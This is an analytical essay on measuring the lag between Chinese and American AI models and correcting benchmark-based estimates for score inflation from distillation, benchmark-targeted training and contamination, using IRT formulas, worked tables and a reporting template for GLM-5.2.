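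Comparing public and private tests within one subject helps separate differences in skill from the effect of keeping a test private. In science, K3.1 Pro trailed the best model by 29 points on the public test and 27 on the private one, which gives no sign of inflation. In coding, it came first on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was 20 points behind the leader on the private FrontierCode. Differential inflation would produce that contrast, and K3.1 Pro is the model that listed hidden rules from Terminal-Bench in the recall tests. But FrontierCode also grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, which takes more than passing tests, so a difference in skill could explain some of the contrast. According to ITHome, DeepSeek scored 28% on FrontierCode and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, so Chinese models don't trail every leading American lab there.

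Smaller training budgets could explain much of the remaining pattern. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Smaller models tend to remember fewer facts, and half of HLE-Diamond's questions test knowledge. Training a model for long agent tasks takes a lot of reinforcement learning, which is expensive. A lab with a tenth of the computing power might therefore do worst on the tests that the new index emphasises, whether they are public or private. Nobody has tested this directly. DeepSeek's rapid rise on ARC-AGI-2 also shows that a cheap model can sometimes catch up quickly on a private reasoning test.

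To convert the 12-point gap into a lag in months, an analyst would need scores on the new version for American models from 2025 and early 2026. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside the new version. That index suits this purpose better because it places models released since November 2022 on one scale.

By late November the gap had grown again, to 18 points. This time the change reflects real progress, because a stronger American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had appeared. It was expensive to run, at $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Ahmed says tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation put further pressure on Chinese labs. These may affect future models but don't explain why the gap jumped when the tests changed.

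### Is distillation the cause?

An analyst can correct an estimate of today's lag without knowing what caused the inflation, but forecasting the lag requires knowing the cause. Blocking distillation should make Chinese scores more reliable if distillation is inflating them, but it won't help if the cause is labs training for benchmarks.

The Decoder attributed Kimi K3's weak hacking scores to distillation, because the Claude answers that Moonshot allegedly copied were filtered. The British and American institutes had also switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the tests measured skills that a lab copying the public product could hardly have seen. More generally, thezvi argues that distilled models do too well on benchmarks and common tasks and badly on rare ones, so their scores hide part of the gap. thezvi suspects that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 heavily from Claude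 Opus, but offers no measurement that links distillation to inflation.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is evidence against The Decoder's explanation. American agencies also accuse Z.ai of distilling American models, and Anthropic's filters would have blocked Z.ai in the same way, yet GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Whatever limited K3 therefore didn't limit every lab facing the same accusation.

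GLM-5.1 is a more direct counterexample to the claim that a distilled model is always weaker than its teacher outside public benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Z.ai allegedly distilled it from, on a firm's internal security test. GLM-5.1 scored higher overall on ten scenarios, which the firm ran with budgets of five million and 25 million tokens. It had also beaten Opus 4.6 on many public benchmarks, so the private and public results agreed. Ten scenarios from one firm are weak evidence about general ability, and the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1.

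Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored well on public benchmarks and very poorly on the firm's test, as we would expect if its public scores were inflated. Qwen 3.6 Plus, one generation later, did well on both. If Alibaba distilled both models, distillation alone can't explain why only Qwen 3.5 did poorly on the firm's test.

Benchmark-targeted training explains the coding results at least as well as distillation does, and it doesn't require a teacher model. A model trained this way should do worse on an unfamiliar test of the same skill, as K3.1 Pro did on FrontierCode. A shortage of computing power should lead to weak results on knowledge and long tasks even when the questions are public, as on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. American labs' more varied data is another possible cause, but the published scores don't allow a clean test of it.

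These causes can also work together. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation makes training several times more efficient, so it probably makes up for part of the shortage of computing power and shortens the real lag. Epoch AI also thinks distilled models may be more "benchmaxxed" (optimised for particular benchmarks), but its example is OpenAI's mini models, which often do worse at recalling facts. If American labs' distilled models share this weakness, it is less likely to inflate Chinese models' scores more than American ones. For GLM-5.3, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers the simpler explanation that Z.ai is very good at what it does and has worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone.

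### The experiment that would settle it

To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would train copies of one base model in different ways. One copy would learn from a stronger model's outputs, and another from the same amount of text from other sources, such as its own checked solutions. Both would then go through the same reinforcement learning and take a public benchmark and a fresh twin of equal difficulty. If P is the public score and H the score on the fresh twin, the effect of distillation on inflation is

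(P − H) with teacher outputs − (P − H) without them

A positive result would mean that distillation inflates scores more than ordinary training does. Training a third copy on teacher outputs for prompts that resemble the benchmark would show whether the choice of prompts causes the extra inflation.

The researchers would also have to test the base model before training, using the same answer format and numerical precision as the other models. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a study of medical models, the base model answered in a different format from the distilled students and ran at higher precision. The study lists both differences as weaknesses in its design and notes that learning the expected format may be enough to raise a student's score.

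The closest published experiment addresses a narrower question. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the outputs of two versions of a larger one. Only one version had trained on benchmark questions. The outputs were either answers to general questions or lists of numbers, and neither contained benchmark material.

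| Test and type of teacher output | Student before | After learning from the ordinary teacher | After learning from the benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, general answers | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, number lists | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, general answers | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, number lists | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |

The student gained more from the benchmark-trained teacher every time, even when it received only numbers. If this holds for larger models, a lab's model could inherit benchmark preparation from a teacher in a way that a text filter could not detect.

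The GPQA result is weaker evidence than it looks. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%, and the five-point gain is ten questions. By the formula used earlier for AIME, chance could produce a difference of up to about nine points between two unrelated tests of that size. The gains on ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions, are too big to be chance. But the teacher in that experiment had trained only on separate practice questions, so the student may have gained real knowledge of science. The team ran most versions only once and had no new, matching version of either test.

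The ordinary teacher's effect is more relevant to Chinese labs. Learning from it changed the student's scores by −2.6 to +2.0 points, with no consistent direction, so distillation by itself didn't inflate public scores in this experiment. But the teacher was a small model, and neither the general answers nor the number lists were meant to teach science.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version was trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another was trained on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of all six benchmarks, and averaged 53.3%. A third was trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2%. Contamination therefore raised the average by almost 11 points, while much more clean data raised it by almost 19. None of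 the versions was tested on a matched set of held-out questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of either gain would carry over to new questions.

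## Correcting a lag estimate for inflation

An analyst can correct a lag estimate for inflation in four ways: use only held-out tests, add a fixed number of months to the estimate, lower the Chinese model's score by its measured inflation, or build an allowance for public tests into the IRT model behind the index. Each method needs different data, and their estimates for the same model can differ by several months.

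### Using held-out tests only

The simplest correction is to ignore public benchmarks and measure the lag on held-out tests alone. The analyst needs scores on the same held-out test for the Chinese model and for enough older American models to find the one it matches. Evaluators mostly test new models, so the older scores are often missing. Kimi K3's lags on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath are only minimums for this reason. On PortBench, the oldest American frontier model with a published score is Opus 4.6, which beat both Chinese models that CAISI tested.

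An analyst can fill the gap by assuming a pace of progress. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success, a score p is worth

400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points

Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench converts to 70 points and GLM-5.2's 41.7% to −58, a difference of 129 when calculated before rounding. If American scores were rising by about 54 points a month, an American model would have reached GLM-5.2's level 2.4 months before Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 was 4.3 months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so the lag on PortBench alone is about 6.7 months. The same calculation gives 4.7 months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, much less than the eight months CAISI estimated from its whole suite.

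Both figures depend on Opus 4.6 being the first American model to score 60%. An OpenAI model may have reached that score earlier, since GPT-5.5 did much better on PortBench than Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8. In that case, the true lags are longer.

Even with complete data, a lag estimated from one held-out test applies to only one skill and is imprecise. CAISI gives V4 Pro's PortBench score a standard error of 5.4 percentage points, which is about 38 points on CAISI's scale, or 0.7 months of lag. Held-out tests can also mislead if their tasks have leaked to one side, or if a lab has trained on the same type of task.

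### Adding a fixed number of months

An analyst who has only a public-benchmark lag can add a standard correction of four months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The correction is the difference between the midpoints of these ranges, but the ranges allow anything from two to six months.

The same midpoints would also justify multiplying the public lag by 1.8 instead of adding four months. Both rules give nine months for a public lag of five, but adding gives a larger estimate for shorter lags. Kimi K3 was 1.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which was mostly public at the time, so adding gives 5.2 months and multiplying gives 2.2. K3's lags of at least 5.3 months on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.1 on FrontierMath favour adding, though one model isn't enough to decide between the rules.

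The four-month figure is an average for open models against closed ones, so it may not fit a particular Chinese model. It also includes the effects of everything else that separated the two groups of tests, such as poor hosting, leaks to American labs and differences in subject. Because the figure is fixed, it doesn't account for changes in Chinese labs' training methods. The study appeared before Kimi K3, and the rule would apply the same four months to a lab that has since stopped preparing for public benchmarks as to one that prepares more than ever. The rule is suitable for a rough check or for adjusting someone else's headline figure.

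### Lowering the score by differential inflation

If a Chinese and an American model have both taken a held-out test and a comparable public one, their scores can be used to estimate the differential inflation between them. Let L be a score converted to points. Then

D = (L_US − L_Chinese on the held-out test) − (L_US − L_Chinese on the public test)

If the American lead is the same on both tests, D is zero. If the lead is larger on the held-out test, D is positive, and the Chinese model's public score overstates its ability by D points relative to the American model's.

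The next step is to lower the Chinese model's ability by D and match dates again on the line fitted to the American frontier. If the frontier gains g points a month, the matching date moves back by D/g months, so

adjusted lag = raw lag + D/g

D and g have to be on the same scale, so an analyst can't divide a D in CAISI's points by the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures on its own index.

V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 show how this works, with SWE-bench Verified as the public test and PortBench as the held-out one.

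1. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, or 252 points, and V4 Pro scored 73.6%, or 178 points. The American lead is 74 points.
2. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, or 220 points, and V4 Pro scored 43.8%, or −43 points. The lead is 263 points.
3. D is 263 − 74, or 189 points.
4. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which CAISI rates at 1260, the American frontier gained 54 points a month. That pace takes V4 Pro's 800 as GPT-5's rating, because CAISI doesn't print one but found the two models similar.
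5. The correction is 189/54, or 3.5 months.

With Opus 4.6 in place of GPT-5.5, D is only 62 points and the correction is 1.1 months.

### Why the reference model changes the answer

A model's public advantage is its score on the public test minus its score on the held-out test, in points. D also equals the Chinese model's public advantage minus the American model's. The table gives the public advantage of each of the seven models with published scores on both tests.

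| Model | SWE-bench Verified | In points | PortBench | In points | Public advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 252 | 78.0% | 220 | 32 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 374 | 80.1% | 242 | 132 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 230 | 60% | 70 | 160 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 73.6% | 178 | 43.8% | −43 | **221** |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 173 | 41% | −63 | 236 |
| **GLM-5.2** | 75.3% | 194 | 41.7% | −58 | **252** |
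| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 332 | 60.7% | 76 | 256 |

The American models' public advantages run from 32 to 256 points, and those of both Chinese models fall within that range. GPT-5.5 did almost as well on PortBench as on SWE-bench Verified, so any model compared with it looks inflated. By the same method, Opus 4.8 has a D of 224 points against GPT-5.5, which is higher than the D of either Chinese model.

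| American reference model | D for V4 Pro | Correction in months | D for GLM-5.2 | Correction in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 189 | 3.5 | 220 | 4.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 89 | 1.7 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 62 | 1.1 | 92 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −15 | −0.3 | 16 | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | newer than V4 Pro | | −4 | −0.1 |

The corrections range from about zero to four months. An analyst should correct against the American model that the Chinese one appears to match, because a backward-looking lag is that model's age. If both scores are equally inflated, the match is sound, even if another American model's score isn't inflated. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Opus 4.6 is therefore a suitable reference, and the correction raises the lag from two months to 3.1. GPT-5.5 is the wrong reference because V4 Pro didn't match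 it on either test. Even its correction of 3.5 months would raise the lag only to 5.5 months, short of CAISI's eight. This fits the earlier finding that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference between the two estimates.

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is therefore the natural reference for that claim, and the correction is close to zero. CAISI's overall match to GPT-5.2 needs a different reference, but CAISI has not published a PortBench score for GPT-5.2. The safest substitute is a model released around the same time. Opus 4.6, released two months after GPT-5.2, gives 92 points. Averaging all five American models in the table gives 89, so the two substitutes produce similar results in this case.

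D is also subject to chance, because it combines four uncertain scores. Dividing the standard error of a score p by p(1 − p) converts it to log-odds, and multiplying by 174 converts that to points. The four standard errors for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 combine to 56 points, so the 95% range for D is 189 ± 111 points, or a correction of 1.5 to 5.5 months. For GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, the range is −4 ± 103 points, or −2.0 to +1.8 months. With only one pair of tests, an analyst can't distinguish a correction of one month from none.

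Faulty tasks can also distort D. Suppose 10% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks rejected every correct solution, so that a perfect model would score 90%. The odds of solving a sound task would then be p/(0.9 − p). GPT-5.5's public lead over V4 Pro would grow from 74 to 121 points, and D would fall from 189 to 142. The other 47 points of apparent inflation would have arisen because the faulty tasks understated GPT-5.5's public lead.

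The pace g is also rough. CAISI rates Opus 4.6 at 999, so the frontier gained at least 33 points a month between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, and at most 103 a month between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The correction moves the match back in time, so the relevant pace is the one before the matched model came out. At 33 points a month, V4 Pro's correction against Opus 4.6 would be 1.9 months instead of 1.1. The slope of the line CAISI fits through the American frontier models would be a better value for g than a calculation from two models, but CAISI doesn't publish it.

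### Adding a public-test term to the IRT model

Two tests are a thin basis for a correction. An analyst with results on many tasks can estimate inflation for all models at once by adding a term to the IRT formula:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − δ + πx

As before, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The new term π is the model's advantage on public tasks, and x is 1 for a public task and 0 for a held-out one. The analyst needs task-by-task results for many models on both kinds of test, all from the same evaluator. CAISI has these results but publishes only averages.

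This formula has no single solution. If the analyst adds 50 points to every model's π and 50 points to the difficulty of every public task, the fit stays the same, because the two changes cancel on public tasks and held-out tasks don't involve π. The analyst therefore can't tell from the results whether public tasks are easy or every model prepared for them.

The solution is to set π to zero for one reference model, so that every other π is an advantage relative to that model. With GPT-5.5 at zero, the two software tests give V4 Pro a π of 189 and Opus 4.8 a π of 224. With Opus 4.8 at zero, V4 Pro gets −35 and GPT-5.5 gets −224. The difference between V4 Pro and Opus 4.8 is 35 points either way. The statistical model therefore can't measure the total inflation in any score, but a lag depends only on differences.

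Educational testers have the same problem with differential item functioning, where a question is easier for one group of pupils than for another group of equal ability. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) explains that these effects cannot be separated from a real difference in ability between the groups without further assumptions. Testers therefore choose "anchor" questions that they believe are equally hard for both groups. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives a five-question example in which two choices of anchor imply different gaps in ability between the groups but fit the pupils' answers identically.

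The held-out tasks are the anchors in the formula above. Without them, lowering a Chinese model's θ and raising its π by the same amount would fit the results equally well. A suite made up only of public tests therefore can't be corrected this way, however large it is.

A badly chosen anchor can make the other questions look biased. In *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024), anchoring on one exam question made almost all the others appear to differ in difficulty between two groups. Anchoring on a different question left only three that differed substantially, the more plausible result. If PortBench suits American models for reasons unrelated to inflation, using it as the anchor will make every public test look inflated for Chinese models.

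If every model has its own π, the public results show only the sum of a model's θ and π. The held-out tasks alone then determine θ, so the estimated lag is the same as the held-out lag. To get any information about ability from the public tests, the analyst has to restrict π, for example by giving all Chinese models one shared value and all American models zero. On the two software tests, the average public advantage is 237 points for the Chinese models and 163 for the American models, so the shared value would be about 73 points, or 1.4 months.

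Setting one model's π to zero is a harmless convention, but setting it to zero for a whole country assumes that all its models are equally inflated, which the spread from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 contradicts. Another option is to assume that most values of π are zero and let the fitting procedure find the exceptions, as *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) does for exam questions. This fails if most models were prepared for the public tests to different degrees.

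Two studies have tried something close to this method. *GIM* (2026) reports separate ability estimates for 47 model configurations on its benchmark's 615 public tasks and 205 private ones. The median difference between the two estimates was 0.13 in log-odds (23 points on CAISI's scale), and 95% of the differences were below about 0.45 (78 points). No model had the systematic advantage on public tasks that contamination would produce. The benchmark was new, so labs probably had little chance to prepare for it. Differences of this size can therefore arise without inflation, even when the two sets contain the same kind of task. V4 Pro's D of 62 points against Opus 4.6 is within that range.

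Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' results on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases of them. They first tried using models released before a benchmark as a reference group, treating them as clean. One dataset had no such models for nine of 11 benchmarks. In a larger dataset, the clean models were old and weak, and the estimated effect changed sign depending on the averaging method.

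An uncontaminated Llama 2 model then served as the reference. This mattered most for HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Paraphrasing had made its questions harder, so even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased version. Without a reference, the method would have wrongly reported widespread contamination there.

Of the 188 combinations of 47 public models and four benchmarks, only three showed differential contamination against both paraphrased and newly written questions. All three involved models from Chinese companies, two of them Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models and the third 01.AI's Yi-34B. The largest effect, on GSM8K, was 16 percentage points against the paraphrases but only six against the new questions. The other two effects were three to seven points.

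Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination rarely changes the order of models. That is less reassuring for a lag estimate, because the estimate depends on one or two models near the frontier rather than the whole ranking. They also tested old models. Comparing scores on original questions and paraphrases misses contamination in a model that trained on the paraphrases, but comparing scores on the paraphrases and newly written questions catches it. They warn that reinforcement learning can hide memorisation from tests like theirs, so the result may not apply to current reasoning models.

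### Errors in applying a correction

**Correcting twice.** CAISI's eight-month lag for V4 Pro already includes PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which make up about 30% of the weight. Adding the full 3.5 months from the comparison with GPT-5.5 would give 11.5 months and count V4 Pro's poor PortBench result twice. If public tests make up a share w of the index, the correction should be roughly

w × D/g

With w at 0.7, the correction is 2.5 months and the corrected lag is 10.5 months. This still assumes that every public test in the suite is as inflated as SWE-bench Verified. If only SWE-bench Verified is inflated and it has a tenth of the weight, the correction is about a third of a month. The fixed four-month correction scales the same way, shrinking to 1.6 months on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, where private test sets and held-out answers make up 60% of the weight.

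A correction estimated from one model may not apply to a whole country's models. With Opus 4.6 as the reference, GLM-5.2's correction is 50% larger than V4 Pro's, though the two models came out less than two months apart. Results also changed between two Alibaba models, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Inflation varies between benchmarks too. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflated AIME 2025 scores, so a correction from a coding test could be far too large for a mathematics test. China's lag at a given date depends on its best model at that date, so the correction should come from that model. Epoch AI found that, after 2023, the lag ranged from four to 14 months, so even an accurate correction for one date may not suit another.

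**Treating a difference in skills as inflation.** V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96.4% on PUMaC 2024, a public set of competition mathematics problems. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, GPT-5.5 led by 79% to 46%, or 258 points. An analyst who put those two tests into the formula would find 258 points of "inflation" and add 4.8 months to the lag. But the tests measure different skills, and the scores on the public one are so close to the maximum that they could hide a large lead. GPT-5.5's 100% on another mathematics test can't be used, because the log-odds of a perfect score are infinite. SWE-bench Verified and PortBench are a better pair, since both test programming, but fixing a bug and porting a whole program are different tasks. Part of every D in the tables above therefore probably comes from a difference in skills.

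Comparing a backward-looking lag with a forward-looking one can suggest inflation where there may be none. In July 2026 scaling01 put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier, looking backward, and projected that Chinese models would take 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview. Treating the first figure as the public lag and the second as the true one would imply about six months of inflation. The projection is longer because it starts from a stronger American model and assumes slower Chinese progress. Ahmed's figure of up to nine months is also a projection, of how far the lag could grow if tighter controls slow Chinese labs. Correcting a forward-looking lag requires dividing D by the Chinese rate of progress instead of the American one, which adds another uncertain forecast.

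### A reporting template

Readers can check a corrected lag only if the report also gives the raw lag and each step of the correction. The template below shows these for GLM-5.2, starting from the fact that CAISI matched the model to GPT-5.2 overall.

| Item | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Type of lag | backward-looking, between public releases |
| Chinese model and date | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open-weight), 16 June 2026 |
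| Matched American model and date | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, closed), 11 December 2025 |
| Evaluator and settings | CAISI, on its own servers, using an eight-bit version of the weights |
| Tests behind the raw lag | 15 benchmarks in four fields, about an eighth of the weight private |
| **Raw lag** | **6.1 months** |
| Tests behind the correction | SWE-bench Verified (public) and PortBench (private) |
| American reference model | Opus 4.6, because GPT-5.2 has no published PortBench score |
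| Differential inflation, D | 92 points (−4 to 220 with other reference models) |
| Frontier's monthly gain, g | 54 points |
| Public share of the index, w | 0.875, assuming equal weight for each field |
| **Correction** | **+1.5 months (0 to +3.6)** |
| **Adjusted lag** | **7.6 months** |
| **Range** | **6 to 10 months** |
| Other estimates | 6.7 months on PortBench alone; 9.6 with the fixed four-month rule, scaled by w |

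The range comes from the choice of reference model. Chance alone would put a margin of about 1.6 months on either side of the central figure, if Opus 4.6's scores are as precise as Opus 4.8's. Allowing for both would widen the range to about 4 to 11 months.

The 7.6-month figure also depends on the assumption that GLM-5.2's public scores in mathematics, science and hacking are as inflated as its software score. CAISI has no private test in those fields to check this. If only SWE-bench Verified is inflated, the correction falls to 0.2 months and the adjusted lag to 6.3 months.

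Epoch AI's index is a useful comparison because it relies on different data. Without any correction, it puts GLM-5.2 behind by 6.9 months. The 90% interval for the model's score is 150.2 to 154.0, which corresponds to lags of 8.3 to 6.1 months, measured from the earliest American model that scored at least as high. The index already includes some private tests, so adding the full correction to the 6.9 months would repeat the double-counting error.

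GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about seven and a half months behind the best American models, with a plausible range of six to ten months. The estimate before correcting for benchmark inflation was 6.1 months, and the correction is based on one pair of software tests.
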